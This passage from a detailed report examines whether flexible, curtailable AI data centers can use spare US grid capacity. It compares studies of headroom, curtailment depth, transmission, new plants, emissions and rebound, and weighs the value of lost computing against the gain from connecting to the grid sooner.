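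The calculation also left out the time that power plants need to start up or change their output. If large sites are slow to cut their power use, the grid needs other reserves in the meantime, but cutting it too fast may disturb the voltage on weak parts of the network.

Other choices in the study lower the estimate. Utilities plan to have more generation than their record demand requires, and the Duke ceiling leaves out this reserve. Real data centers don't run at full power every hour, so they would need to give up less energy than the constant load in the calculation. Removing suspicious spikes from the demand records may also have lowered some ceilings too far.

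The reserve is the largest of these, but it shouldn't count fully in favor of new data centers. Utilities hold it for plant breakdowns and weather worse than forecast, but the Duke calculation leaves out breakdowns. A utility that gave the whole reserve to new customers would have none left when plants broke down.

### How the figure changed as it spread

A press release from Duke's Nicholas Institute (2025) rounded 98 GW up to nearly 100 GW. Latitude Media reported the same day that the country could add more than 100 GW, which requires a curtailment rate above 0.5%. A Council on Foreign Relations article said the existing system could power huge additions of data centers "with no new grid or power plant infrastructure". Norris and colleagues had warned against that reading, writing that the country could not expect to meet near- and medium-term demand without new peaking plants or a larger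 grid.

Emerald AI and Nvidia have since described the figure in different ways. In March 2026, DIGITIMES reported their estimate as up to 100 GW from using existing resources better and "selectively adding new generation", and Fortune called it a longer-term goal. In April, the company description in the Stanford Sustainability Forum's *Emerald AI* (2026) put it at roughly 100 GW on existing infrastructure, "without waiting years for new transmission and generation". The DIGITIMES version is easier to defend. The Duke study did not examine power lines, so it doesn't support the promise about transmission.

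The study was influential well before the alliance adopted the figure. Duke Today's *Climate Pathfinder* (2025) calls it the most downloaded paper in the institute's history and reports that lead author Tyler Norris testified about it to a House subcommittee. Google cited the study when announcing its first two flexible contracts in August 2025, according to the news page for the Nicholas Institute's *Rethinking Load Growth*.

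Norris joined Google that November while finishing a doctorate at Duke. By the alliance's launch, Harder was quoting Norris as Google's head of advanced energy market innovation. The study came out nine months before Norris joined Google, and other researchers can check its arithmetic because the demand data are public. But Norris now speaks for a company that benefits if regulators act on the result.

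### What a more detailed model found

*Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom* (Johnson, Blanford and Bistline, November 2026), the most thorough published criticism, argues that the 100 GW figure obscures how severe the cuts would be. Johnson and Blanford work at EPRI, which took part in Emerald AI's tests, so the criticism doesn't come from opponents of flexible data centers.

They divided the country into 16 regions and added a constant new load to a grid with the power plants and batteries that existed in 2024. Their model calculated how to run that equipment each hour and how much power to send between regions. They priced curtailment at $100,000 per MWh so that it would occur only as a last resort. The model also calculated where to put the new load to minimize curtailment.

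The results are remarkably close to Duke's, even though the two teams used different regions, years and methods:

| | Norris and colleagues, 98 GW | Johnson and colleagues, 100 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Curtailment rate | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Hours a year with any cut | 177 | 146 |
| Hours with a cut over 25% | 71 | 66 |
| Hours with a cut over 50% | 22 | 26 |
| Average length of an event | 2.1 hours | 5 hours |

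Besides the energy cut over a year, the Duke study reported the number of hours with cuts, the length of events and the share of the load that could keep running. Johnson and colleagues therefore treat it unfairly when they complain that existing estimates report only the annual energy cut. The most useful addition in their paper is the deepest cut, which the Duke study did not report. With 100 GW of new load, 15 of the 16 regions need a cut of more than 90% in at least one hour. Seven regions need one even with 25 GW. Cuts that deep are needed for about three hours a year on average, and at most eight.

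Limiting the program to fewer data centers would therefore make deep cuts rarer, but they would still be needed. Johnson and colleagues make the comparison with Phoenix themselves and conclude that a 25% cut for three hours is much too shallow. In most regions, a site would have to disconnect or have enough equipment to replace nearly all its grid power.

A battery sized for the two-hour average in the Duke study would run out early in the longest events. At 100 GW, the longest event lasts 13 hours in the average region and 43 hours in the worst.

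Johnson and colleagues also write that 100 GW is about twice what their idealized cases support within practical limits. That conclusion rests partly on judgment, because the grid in their model does serve 100 GW at a 0.5% curtailment rate. Cuts are easier to manage at 50 GW, where the average region needs them in only 16 hours a year and no event lasts longer than eight hours. But 14 of the 16 regions still need a cut of more than 90%, so a strict limit on the depth of cuts would rule out most of the 50 GW as well.

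They describe their results as upper bounds, since they used a single year of weather and ignored power lines within each region. But they also assumed that no region had surplus generation in 2024, which lowers the estimate for any region that had more plants than it needed.

### Where developers want to build

Location may reduce the usable headroom more than any of these modeling choices. EPRI's middle projection is that data centers will grow by 49 GW between 2024 and 2030. Johnson and colleagues compared the best places for that growth with the places developers have announced. About 40% of the announced demand is in Texas and the South Atlantic region, which includes Virginia. The South Atlantic would get 13 GW under the developers' plans, compared with less than 4 GW under the model's placement.

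With the announced locations and no new plants, data centers in the South Atlantic would have to cut their annual energy use by about 2%, over more than 550 hours across 88 events. Every region would stay below 0.1% if data centers were built in the best locations, but six regions could not keep to that limit with the announced sites. Spare grid capacity in a distant region would help a utility in one of those six only if developers agreed to build there.

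*Shift or curtail?* (2026) makes a related objection that the Duke method finds how much load fits under present peaks, but not where on the network flexibility is needed or when utilities would otherwise have built the deferred capacity. Timing matters because data centers may not want to stay flexible forever. Ben Hertz-Shargel of Wood Mackenzie, quoted in ECD Online's *Is data centre development outpacing the grid?*, said that "firm grid service is the goal". Norris and colleagues also expected a customer paying for firm service to face cuts only until the utility finished its upgrades. If the 98 GW later became firm load, utilities would still have to build much of the deferred capacity.

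The Duke researchers had not published a direct reply to Johnson and colleagues by early December 2026, but they had conceded several of the main points in advance. Norris presented the study in New England in March 2025, six weeks after its release. One of the study's aims, according to the slides (Nicholas Institute, *Rethinking Load Growth*, 2025), was to encourage more precise estimates for each balancing authority. Two of Norris's former colleagues, Martin Ross and Jackson Ewing, published a follow-up in February 2026 that models new power plants. Ewing told Latitude Media that flexibility "is not some panacea". The follow-up model, too, leaves out the strict availability that cloud customers require and how a utility would enforce a promise to disconnect.

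## Grid models with power lines, new plants and prices

The Duke headroom count leaves out power lines and the energy that new data centers use during the rest of the year. Researchers who have modeled lines, plants and prices still find that flexibility helps, but that batteries, generators and the utility's own switches often contribute more than computing does.

### Six possible sites on a real network

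In *Flexible Data Centers*, Brancucci, Cutler and colleagues (2025) came closest to modeling a real connection decision. They took a utility's own model of its network in PJM's region and added a 500 MW data center at each of six possible sites, one at a time. For each site, they simulated every hour of a year and checked whether the grid could withstand the loss of a major component.

The researchers came from Camus, encoord and Princeton University. Camus and encoord sell grid-planning software, and both became launch partners of the alliance nine months later. Google paid for the study and reviewed it before publication, and Sivaram commented on drafts.

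Two of the six sites had enough line capacity for the whole data center. At the other four, the lines fell short for only a few hours a year:

| Site | Power available in every hour | Hours a year with a cut | Deepest cut | Longest event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koala | 326 MW | 7 | 109 MW | 4 hours |
| Whale | 322 MW | 11 | 113 MW | 4 hours |
| Pony | 314 MW | 13 | 121 MW | 5 hours |
| Hare | 154 MW | 35 | 281 MW | 16 hours |

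The animal names are code names for the real locations. The simulated data centers never drew more than about 435 MW of their 500 MW, so the deepest cut was 25% of actual peak demand at Koala, 26% at Whale, 28% at Pony and 65% at Hare. A computing cut like the one in Phoenix would be just enough for Koala and almost enough for Whale and Pony, if the operator could hold it for up to five hours.

Brancucci and colleagues agree that reducing computing alone could provide Koala's power cuts, but with no margin for error. For Hare, they combined a 25% computing cut with about 150 MW of four-hour batteries and 50 to 60 MW of gas generators.

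These measures deal only with power lines. The study assumes that PJM has no generation to spare, so every site would also face about 32 hours of cuts a year, in two or three spells of extreme weather lasting up to 16 hours each. The owner would have to bring new supply for the firm part of the site's demand.

To meet Koala's 326 MW of firm demand, the plan includes 202 MW of on-site gas generators and contracts for 2,000 MW of solar farms. PJM counts only about 6% of a solar farm's rated output toward meeting peak demand, so the solar covers 118 MW. Flexibility lets Koala avoid waiting for a new power line, but the region still has to add power plants.

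The study's main claim is that such sites could connect three to five years sooner. This follows largely from its assumptions that a data center takes two years to build and major line upgrades take five to seven. The curtailment hours are stronger evidence because they come from a real network. Brancucci and colleagues caution, however, that other sites in the same territory might need more curtailment.

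### Delaying work or moving it elsewhere

*To Defer or To Shift?* (Chen and Zheng, 2026) compares delaying flexible computing work with moving it to another site, using standard test networks. Its model first calculates how much generation to build, then how to run the plants and the computing at the lowest total cost. It covers 30 representative days.

In a test on a network with 14 connection points, 60% of the data center load could move between sites. In the most extreme case, data centers used one and a half times as much power as everyone else, and moving work between sites reduced the generation capacity the network needed by more than 21%.

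The result depended on how congested the lines were. With 20% more line capacity, investment in new plants fell steadily as more of the work became movable. With the original lines, investment sometimes rose. In one case, spending on generation rose by 7.1% even though the total cost fell by 3.5%. Moving the work gave it access to cheap plants that congestion had previously blocked, so building more of them became worthwhile.

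They tested delaying jobs on a 240-point model of the western grid, and a delay of three hours brought nearly all the benefit. This is encouraging for everyday operation, because many jobs can wait three hours, but it is weaker evidence about emergencies. The study's thirty representative days may not include the worst heat wave of the decade, and Johnson and colleagues found that the longest event lasts 13 hours in the average region.

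Chen and Zheng measured how much generation the grid would need. They did not measure how much larger a data center could connect, which would require a model that holds the grid fixed and increases the data center's size until part of the grid overloads.

### When the utility's switches do more than the data center

Fatima and Li (2026) took that approach in *Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity Through Coordinated Grid and Data Center*. They adapted a standard test network into a local network with 116 connection points and three substations. They then placed a data center at a weak point and looked for the most computing equipment the network could support over a day.

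Without any flexibility, the result was about 10.6 MW for a site with a mix of training and inference. In the flexible case, the site could postpone 5% of its work by up to three hours and use part of its backup battery. The utility could also lower its voltage slightly and change which substation supplied the site.

| Measure | Added computing capacity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Postpone 5% of the work | 0.34 MW | Computing |
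| Use the backup battery | 0.40 MW | Battery |
| Both of these | 0.42 MW | Computing and battery |
| Switch to another substation | 4.76 MW | Utility |
| All measures together | 5.30 MW | All three |

Switching helped so much because the problem was local. The voltage near the data center fell to its lower limit while the nearest substation still had power to spare. The utility could supply the area from a different substation by opening one switch and closing another. Lowering the voltage added essentially nothing.

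The 5% assumption looks low compared with the cuts in Phoenix, but raising it barely helped, and with all the other measures in use, going above about 5% to 10% made no difference. In this model, the data center must finish all postponed work within three hours, using the same chips. Other customers on the network use only about 3.5 MW, so the data center causes most of the peak itself, and there is no period of low demand to move work into.

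Training sites gained least because they ran at nearly 99% of their peak all day and had almost no free chips for catching up on postponed work. Postponing work and using the battery together added 2.1% at a training site and 5.4% at an inference site. A site that could leave work unfinished until the next day would probably gain more.

The battery also provides emergency backup. If the owner wants an hour of backup instead of half an hour, the same battery can support only an 8 MW site.

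Location mattered more than any of this. At two stronger connection points, the network could support about 15 to 16 MW from the start, and switching added nothing. Choosing better sites could therefore avoid some of these problems. The Salata Institute's *Making room for data centers without derailing the energy transition* (2026) describes a proposal to replace the usual process, in which developers choose a site and then wait years to learn whether the grid can serve it.

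Brancucci and colleagues found another effective measure that utilities can take. Utilities usually give a power line a fixed limit, though cold air and wind cool the line and let it carry more. When the researchers adjusted the limits for the weather, Koala and Hare needed no line-related cuts at 500 MW, and Hare needed only three hours of cuts a year at 700 MW. The researchers call their modeling simple and say real lines need detailed study. Still, the results give utilities a good reason to check their own equipment before asking a data center to slow its computing.

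### How many new plants flexibility avoids

Researchers use a capacity expansion model to estimate how many new plants flexibility makes unnecessary. The model calculates the cheapest combination of plants to build, retire and run.

The Princeton part of the PJM study used GenX, a model of this kind. In the model, each additional gigawatt of inflexible data centers led to 2.17 GW of new plants and batteries by 2030. The total exceeds 1 GW because solar, wind and batteries count for only part of their rated output at the peak. When the grid could cut off 20% of the new demand during shortages, the new capacity was 273 MW lower, or 13%. When it could cut off 60%, the new capacity was 963 MW lower, or 44%. The model doesn't distinguish a site that slows its chips from one that starts a generator.

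Ross and Ewing's follow-up to the Duke headroom study takes the question nationwide and looks ahead five to ten years. The Nicholas Institute's *Key Takeaways* (2026) and an interview with Latitude Media describe three levels of flexibility over time:

| What data centers do | Reduction in new gas capacity |
|---|---|
| Disconnect fully in the costliest 1% or 2% of peak hours | 10% to 15%, up to about 12 GW |
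| Keep 20% of demand flexible all year | Nearly 20% |
| Keep 50% of demand flexible all year | Nearly half |

The "1% or 2%" in the mildest scenario is a share of hours, not a cut in the peak demand of the data centers or the grid. If it refers to all the hours in a year, the sites would disconnect for 88 to 175 hours. The Nicholas Institute calls such measures modest. They do reduce total energy use only modestly, but a full disconnection is four times as deep as the cut in Phoenix.

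If 12 GW is 15% of the new gas capacity, the model builds about 80 GW without flexibility and about 68 GW with it. This is consistent with Duke's earlier figure of 98 GW because that figure covers only peak demand, while Ross and Ewing's model also accounts for reserves and minimizes the cost of energy for the rest of the year. Many of the gas plants it builds are efficient combined-cycle units, which make sense when a plant will run for thousands of hours. Disconnecting data centers for a hundred hours removes little of the need for these plants.

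Moving computing work around the country to follow cheap generation could avoid even more gas capacity than changing when it runs, according to the Nicholas Institute. Ross and Ewing present their numbers as "illustrative of broad trends", so the pattern across the scenarios deserves more weight than any single figure.

Utilities will avoid building these plants only if their planners count on the cuts. ESIG (2026), an association of grid planners and engineers, recommends treating flexibility as a planned resource from the start. NERC did something similar when it lowered its 2026 summer demand forecast for Texas by 3.7 GW, or 4.6%, citing data centers that the grid operator can cut off in emergencies, according to Developments Today's *Flexible demand is becoming a grid resource*.

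Energy Central's *Is data center flexibility a ‘regulatory fiction’?* summarizes an estimate by PJM's independent market monitor that capacity costs could rise from about $400 million to more than $5.4 billion if 10% of new AI demand were not cut when needed.

### System costs and customers' bills

Ross and Ewing estimate that flexibility would save the electricity system $40 billion to $150 billion over the next decade in most of their scenarios. Retail prices would be about 0.5% to 2.8% lower, which would save a household with a $150 monthly bill between 75 cents and $4.20 a month. Data centers would pay $2.50 to $8 less per MWh.

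These savings are relative to a future in which the same data centers run inflexibly, so they don't mean that bills would fall from today's level. Senga, Wang and Knittel (2026) show how much this choice of baseline matters in *Flexible data centers reduce power system costs but can increase emissions*. The three MIT researchers used a version of GenX to model Texas, the Mid-Atlantic and the western states, which together account for 82% of projected American data center demand in 2030.

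All of the flexibility in the model comes from rescheduling computing. Data centers normally run at about 80% of capacity, which leaves room to catch up. In the most flexible case, all of the work can move up to 24 hours earlier or later.

| Region | Change in system cost from flexibility | Change in emissions from flexibility | Emissions added by data center growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | −5.3% | −38.5% | +58% |
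| Mid-Atlantic | −4.6% | +4.2% | +20% |
| Western states | −2.8% | −1.8% | +24% |

Data center growth raises the total cost of the Texas system by as much as 30%. If the cost rises from 100 to 130, the 5.3% saving from near-perfect flexibility lowers it to about 123, which recovers less than a quarter of the increase. Customers' rates need not rise by the same percentage, because the data centers also buy a lot of electricity and so help pay for the system.

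In Texas, saving 2% requires 21% to 49% of the computing to be able to move, depending on how long it can wait. If only 10% can move, the saving stays below 2% however long the delay. Li found that Alibaba could free 12% of computing power at once, well below that range.

The estimated savings are also optimistic because Senga and colleagues assume that moving work costs nothing and that operators know demand and weather in advance. They don't model grid strain or reliability, so their results are evidence about costs in a typical year but provide little evidence about how many data centers could connect.

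The Brattle estimate that Sivaram cites comes from *The Untapped Grid* (Hledik, Lam and Peters, 2026). GridLab, which works on electricity policy, and the Utilize Coalition, which campaigns for fuller use of the grid, commissioned the report. The coalition's founders include Google, Tesla and Verrus, according to Data Centre Magazine's *How Grid Efficiency Could Unlock up to US$170bn in Savings*. Google and Verrus also belong to the alliance.

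Hledik and colleagues modeled a typical mid-size utility that gains 1 GW of new demand. If the utility takes the usual approach of building new plants and lines, rates rise by 1.4% by 2030. If it instead uses its existing system about 10% more, rates fall by 3.4%. Utility Dive reports that this assumes electricity sales grow by 20% to 30%. The result describes one hypothetical utility under particular conditions, though Sivaram's column presents it as a general rule.

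Latitude Media reports that the alternative combines flexible data centers with home batteries, electric cars, thermostats and other equipment. Much of the benefit may come from that other equipment. The comparison also depends on what the new customers pay. In the usual approach, they pay the national average of 14 cents per kilowatt-hour, which doesn't cover the cost of serving them. If data centers paid their full cost, there would be less reason to raise everyone else's rates, and the gap between the two approaches would shrink.

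The Brattle Group scaled up these results to estimate a national saving of $110 billion to $170 billion over ten years, assuming other utilities resemble the modeled one. Hledik told Latitude Media that the study was a "proof of concept" and that states would need to do their own research.

In the PJM study, each gigawatt of new data center demand adds $764 million a year to the cost of supplying electricity. Making 20% of that demand flexible avoids $78 million, about a tenth. Under the study's plan, the data centers pay another $326 million for generation capacity and $329 million for energy. Other customers are nearly as well off as before, mostly because of these payments rather than the flexibility.

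### Why emissions can rise when costs fall

Moving computing to cheaper hours lowers emissions only if the plants running in those hours are cleaner. Mazumder and Sang (2026) found in *System-Level Impacts of Flexible Data Center Load Scheduling on Cost, Emissions* that flexible jobs on a test grid with 2,000 connection points moved toward hours with low local prices, typically when renewable output was high. But power from a coal plant with spare capacity at night can also be cheap.

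The MIT study's results differ between Texas and the Mid-Atlantic. In the Texas model, wind and solar supply about 54% of electricity. Flexible data centers can use more of this wind and solar power, which makes new wind farms more profitable and causes coal plants to close. Emissions fall below the level expected without any data center growth.

In the Mid-Atlantic, wind and solar supply only 22% of electricity. Once the data centers have used up the cheap renewable power, they shift more work into hours when coal plants would otherwise slow down, which raises those plants' average use from 50% to 59% of capacity. The region still closes some coal plants, but the remaining ones run so much more that total emissions rise.

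Senga and colleagues tested this explanation by changing costs in both regions. When they made wind and solar 30% more expensive in Texas, the renewable share fell to 21% and flexibility raised emissions by up to 5%. When they added a small charge of $10 per tonne of carbon dioxide in the Mid-Atlantic, flexibility lowered emissions by 4%. The effect therefore depends on which plants are available and what they cost.

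Ross and Ewing are more confident that emissions will fall. They accept that flexibility may increase the use of existing fossil fuel plants for a while, but expect it to lower emissions in the long run because utilities will build fewer gas plants. The two studies may differ only because they cover different periods. The MIT results are for 2030, when many coal plants are still open, while Ross and Ewing's reductions build up over the following years. If coal plants stay open longer than planned, those reductions will take longer.

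Brancucci and colleagues estimated that adding on-site batteries, solar panels and gas generators would increase emissions by 3% at Koala and 6% at Hare. The clean energy contracts in their plan would more than offset this increase, but those contracts are separate from flexibility.

### If easier connections bring more data centers

Flexibility can reduce the capacity each data center needs while the total capacity needed keeps growing. If developers can connect to the grid in two years instead of seven, more companies may decide to build, and their demand may use up the capacity that earlier data centers left free. Economists call this a rebound, and it is a serious objection to claims that flexibility will reduce the number of power plants.

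The PJM figures give a rough idea of how much growth would cancel the saving, if every additional gigawatt needs as much new supply as the first:

| Share of new demand the grid can cut | New plants and batteries per GW of data centers | Extra data centers that would cancel the saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.17 GW | – |
| 20% | 1.90 GW | 14% |
| 40% | 1.52 GW | 43% |
| 60% | 1.21 GW | 80% |

At the 20% level, which Brancucci and colleagues use for their main results, a utility would build as much for 11.4 GW of flexible data centers as for 10 GW of inflexible ones. If it connected more than 11.4 GW of flexible data centers, it would build more than it would have for the inflexible ones.

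None of the regional and national studies measures how likely a rebound is. They take the amount of data center demand as given and compare flexible with inflexible operation, which is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of flexibility but assumes that no rebound occurs.

Brancucci and colleagues say that flexible connections could let utilities connect up to three times as much data center capacity within two years. The figure comes from Hare, where the lines could support only 154 MW of the 500 MW without flexible connections. Christopher Knittel, one of the MIT researchers, said in MIT Sloan's *How data centers can better manage energy use* (2026) that technology companies would rather connect a year earlier and slow their computing for a few hours a day than wait.

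But connecting data centers sooner doesn't always mean that more get built. If Hare's owner would have waited seven years for the full 500 MW, a flexible connection brings the demand forward without changing the eventual total. Other shortages, such as chips or construction workers, may also limit how much companies can build. Some developers who can't get a grid connection will build their own gas plants. If a flexible connection persuades them to join the grid instead, demand on the grid rises but the number of data centers stays the same.

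Brancucci and colleagues also modeled adding data centers at all six of their sites at once, each 700 MW instead of 500 MW. Line-related cuts rose from at most 35 hours a year to between 4 and 166 hours, depending on the site. The energy that the worst-affected site had to give up or replace increased more than tenfold. These increases come partly from the sites' larger size, but the sites also compete for the same few lines. Such crowding would eventually discourage some of the growth. A developer who accepts seven hours of cuts may face many more once other data centers connect, unless the contract sets a limit.

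The alliance wants to connect more data centers sooner, so the rebound objection does not weaken its basic proposal. If new data centers fill the freed capacity, the same grid supports more computing. But the objection makes it harder to promise that flexibility will lower total emissions or let a region avoid building power plants, because both depend on how many data centers arrive.

### Year-round energy and shortages that last for days

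Even without a rebound, a data center that disconnects from the grid at the peak still needs electricity for the rest of the year. A 1 GW site that runs at 80% on average and disconnects completely for 88 hours cuts its annual energy use by only about 1%, from roughly 7,000 GWh to 6,940 GWh. With the Duke study's 98 GW of data centers, the new demand would be around 850 terawatt-hours a year, about a fifth of what the United States now uses.

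Existing plants could supply some of this power by running for more hours, but they would burn more fuel and have less time for maintenance. As demand grows, fewer hours have spare capacity. At some point, building an efficient new plant becomes cheaper than running old ones for thousands of extra hours, which is why Ross and Ewing's model keeps adding gas plants even when data centers avoid the peak. John Wilson of the consultancy Grid Strategies told Canary Media that the power needed over a year is "potentially just as big of a story" as peak demand. Hledik told Latitude Media that better use of the grid reduces the need for new infrastructure but doesn't eliminate it.

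During a long cold spell, a shortage can last for days because demand stays high overnight while wind and solar output stays low. A four-hour battery helps on the first evening, but it can't recharge before the next one if the grid has no power to spare. A generator can run as long as it has fuel and its permit allows.

Postponing work becomes harder too. If a data center that normally runs at 80% of capacity stops completely for three days, it needs another 12 days at full power to catch up. If it instead cut computing by 25% over the same period, it would need only three days to catch up, but the other 75% would still need power throughout. A power plant or long-duration storage, owned by either the utility or the data center, would have to supply that power through the third night.

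## Cost calculations: what a curtailed hour of computing is worth

An operator that can cut its power may still refuse, because stopping a chip saves little money. A GPU that accounts for 1.5 kW of a site's power uses about 6 cents of electricity an hour at a wholesale price of $40 per MWh, but it might rent for $3 an hour. If the operator stops it, they save the 6 cents but still have to pay for the chip, the building and the staff.

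### From GPU-hours to megawatt-hours

To put computing and electricity in the same units, divide the rental price of a GPU-hour by the site power per GPU. Site power includes the chip's share of cooling, networking and ordinary processors:

$3 per hour ÷ 1.5 kW = $2 per kWh = $2,000 per MWh

A chip's rental price is a reasonable measure of what an hour of its computing is worth, because a company whose own work is worth less could rent the chip to someone else. Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* and use $2.40 an hour for an H100. They expect frontier training to be worth substantially more, and routine inference possibly less. The argument is weaker for a single afternoon, since an operator can't easily find someone to rent chips for only three hours.

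Late 2026 prices give higher values for newer chips. The rental prices below are for 28 November and come from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

| Chip | Rental price per hour | Site power per chip | Value of computing per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.95 | 1.31 kW | $2,250 |
| H200 | $6.88 | 1.31 kW | $5,250 |
| B200 | $9.52 | 2.23 kW | $4,260 |
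| B300 | $10.85 | 2.12 kW | $5,120 |

The H100 power figure comes from Newkirk and colleagues, who plan about 131 MW for a site with 100,000 of the chips. The H200 gets the same figure because it has the same 700 W rating. For the B200, NVIDIA lists a maximum of about 14.3 kW for a server with eight chips. Multiplying that by 1.25, the ratio NVIDIA gives for this generation, accounts for cooling and other overheads. The B300 figure is the "all-in" power that the chip research firm SemiAnalysis lists for the GB300, the version NVIDIA sells in full racks.

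The prices are much less certain than the power figures. In mid-October, H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The B200's price is harder to establish. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* put it at $3.68 in April 2026, which gives only about $1,650 per MWh. Rental prices rose during 2026, but The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of chips late in the year. A range of about $2,000 to $5,000 per MWh is safer than any single figure.

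Rental prices can also differ from what a company earns with its chips. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that token prices plunged in 2026 even as GPU rentals became more expensive. A company selling cheap inference may therefore earn less per MWh than it could by renting out the same chips.

The formula also assumes that computing and power fall by the same percentage. Under a power cap, training a dense model may slow by about 20% while the site's power draw falls by only 16%, so each MWh freed costs about $2,400 instead of $2,000. For fine-tuning a mixture-of-experts model, the cost is about $1,500.

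### Electricity prices and demand response payments

At ordinary wholesale prices, an operator has almost no financial reason to give up computing. *Optimal Scheduling of Multi-Site AI Data Centers in Day-Ahead Markets* (2026) simulated a year in which several data centers planned their work together. Coordination cut their energy cost by 6.3%, or about $2.50 per MWh, which implies an average price of about $40 per MWh. Moving work into cheaper hours accounted for 2.3 percentage points of the 6.3%, or less than $1 per MWh. The data centers completed the same amount of work with and without coordination. If computing is worth $2,000 per MWh, losing 0.13% of it would have canceled the whole saving.

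Wholesale electricity prices during a shortage can be high enough to justify shutting down GPUs. In February 2021, prices in Texas stayed near the state's cap of $9,000 per MWh for several days, and regulators later lowered the cap to $5,000. At $5,000, an operator paying the wholesale price would be better off stopping its H100s and B200s, and would roughly break even by stopping H200s and B300s. Such prices last only a few hours in most years, and a data center on a fixed-price contract never pays them.

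In *The Flexibility Illusion*, published in his newsletter Compute Heat Rate, Hans Royal estimates that industrial customers such as aluminum smelters would keep running until electricity reaches $60 to $160 per MWh, while AI computing would keep running until it reaches about $6,350 on average. If a grid relies on prices alone to cut demand in a shortage, smelters will shut down while data centers keep drawing power.

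Some demand response programs pay sites for being available all year, which can bring in more than payments for each event. PJM's capacity auction for the year beginning in June 2026 cleared at about $329 per MW per day, or roughly $120,000 per MW a year. A site with a curtailment rate of 0.5% gives up 43.8 MWh per MW each year. That computing is worth about $88,000 on older chips, at $2,000 per MWh, and $187,000 on B200s at November's prices, so the payment would cover the loss only on the older chips.

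### The least valuable work sets the price

These averages overstate the cost of a small cut, because an operator stops its least valuable work first. Royal estimates that frontier inference brings in more than $50,000 per MWh and mid-tier inference about $8,000. For commodity inference, the cheap high-volume kind, *The Flexibility Illusion* gives about $800 and Compute Heat Rate's *The Good Citizen Paradox* about $250. The gap suggests that these estimates are rough, but even $800 is well below the rental value of an H100 per MWh.

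According to Energy Central, the economist Severin Borenstein objects to the common claim that data centers cost so much that they must always run at full capacity. He asks whether running at 100% in a given hour is worth the full cost of supplying the extra power. It may well not be for the last few percent of a site's work in the grid's worst hour.

Colocation companies, which rent space and power to other firms, can't tell which work is least valuable because they don't know what their tenants' servers are doing. Royal argues that they will pay almost any electricity price before they break an uptime guarantee. Large cloud companies can rank their own jobs, but Royal expects them to offer only small cuts, such as 50 MW at a 500 MW site. A 25% cut would interrupt more valuable jobs and so cost more per MWh.

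### What an earlier connection is worth

A developer still waiting for a grid connection faces a different calculation. A month is one twelfth of a year, so connecting a month sooner gains 8.3% of a year's computing. A curtailment rate of 0.5% loses 0.5% of a year's computing each year. One extra month therefore offsets about 17 years of curtailment:

1/12 ÷ 0.005 ≈ 16.7 years

For a site with 100,000 GPUs at Newkirk and colleagues' price of $2.40, a month of computing is worth about $175 million, while a year of curtailment at 0.5% costs $10.5 million. The rental price cancels out of the ratio, so the 17 years don't depend on it. They do depend on the curtailment rate, and on how much of the postponed work the site can make up later:

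| Curtailment rate | Offset by one month, no work recovered | Offset by one month, half recovered | Offset by one year, no work recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 17 years | 33 years | 200 years |
| 1% | 8 years | 17 years | 100 years |
| 2% | 4 years | 8 years | 50 years |
| 5% | 20 months | 40 months | 20 years |

If a site loses 5% of its computing, connecting one month earlier is no longer enough to justify a long contract. But Brancucci and colleagues estimated that flexible connections could let sites connect three to five years earlier. A site that connects three years early and loses 5% of its computing until the utility finishes its upgrades still gets 95% of three years' output instead of none.

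Discounting strengthens the case for connecting early, because the gain comes before the losses. At a discount rate of 7%, losing 0.5% of each year's computing forever costs the same as connecting 26 days late, and losing 5% costs the same as connecting almost nine months late. Contract penalties weaken the case, since a site that fails to make its required power cuts could owe far more than the computing was worth.

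The weakest assumption in this calculation is that a month of delay costs as much as a month of curtailment. An operator that curtails chips it already owns loses nearly the full rental price, but a developer that hasn't yet bought chips loses only the profit the chips would have earned. If a quarter of the rental price is profit, the 17 years shrink to about four, and the 20 months at a 5% rate shrink to five months. Newkirk and colleagues count the full rental price for every month of waiting, which probably overstates the cost of delay for a company that can time its purchases. The full price is a better estimate for companies with finished buildings or chips in storage, and stored chips also lose value. SemiAnalysis' index for the H100 fell from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026.

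### Why faster connection can succeed where bill credits fail

Connecting a month sooner is worth about $1.5 million in rent per MW, at $2,000 per MWh. This helps explain why Isaac Barrow of Portland General Electric considers ordinary bill credits too small. Barrow told Utility Dive that an interconnection agreement with the right incentives would "unlock the next wave of flexibility technologies". A bill credit has to match the value of the computing lost each time the utility asks for a cut, whereas the rent from connecting sooner can exceed the value lost over years of later cuts.

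An operator that agreed to curtailment in exchange for an earlier grid connection has less reason to comply once the site is running. *Data Center Flexibility*, an analysis of the obstacles to these arrangements, finds that avoiding years of delay can be worth billions of dollars to a new project, but that the incentives for data centers already in operation are far less obvious. The operator can't lose the months it gained, so when asked to curtail, it compares the value of the computing, $2,000 or more per MWh, with the penalty for ignoring the request. The contract therefore needs a penalty larger than the value of the computing, or a way for the utility to enforce the cut itself. Payments alone have a poor record, and *Data Center Flexibility* reports that during Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, PJM's demand response customers delivered only 26% to 32% of the expected reductions.

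In the week of the alliance's launch, Greenbaum (2026) reported in *Nvidia And Google Form AI Energy Management Alliance* that unnamed skeptics thought developers might not invest in flexibility at all. If it saved less money than Sivaram claims, Greenbaum wrote, developers might choose a standard connection, especially if that got them running sooner.

The doubt about savings matters little for new sites, because a developer who saves nothing on electricity can still come out far ahead by connecting a year early. The condition about speed matters more, because a developer has no reason to accept curtailment where the grid has room and a firm connection takes no longer. Muthiah and Parmar (2026), two consultants at ICF, write in *How load flexibility buys time for America's data center boom* that the option of refusing it is disappearing in crowded regions, where new customers must increasingly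 bring either their own power or flexibility.

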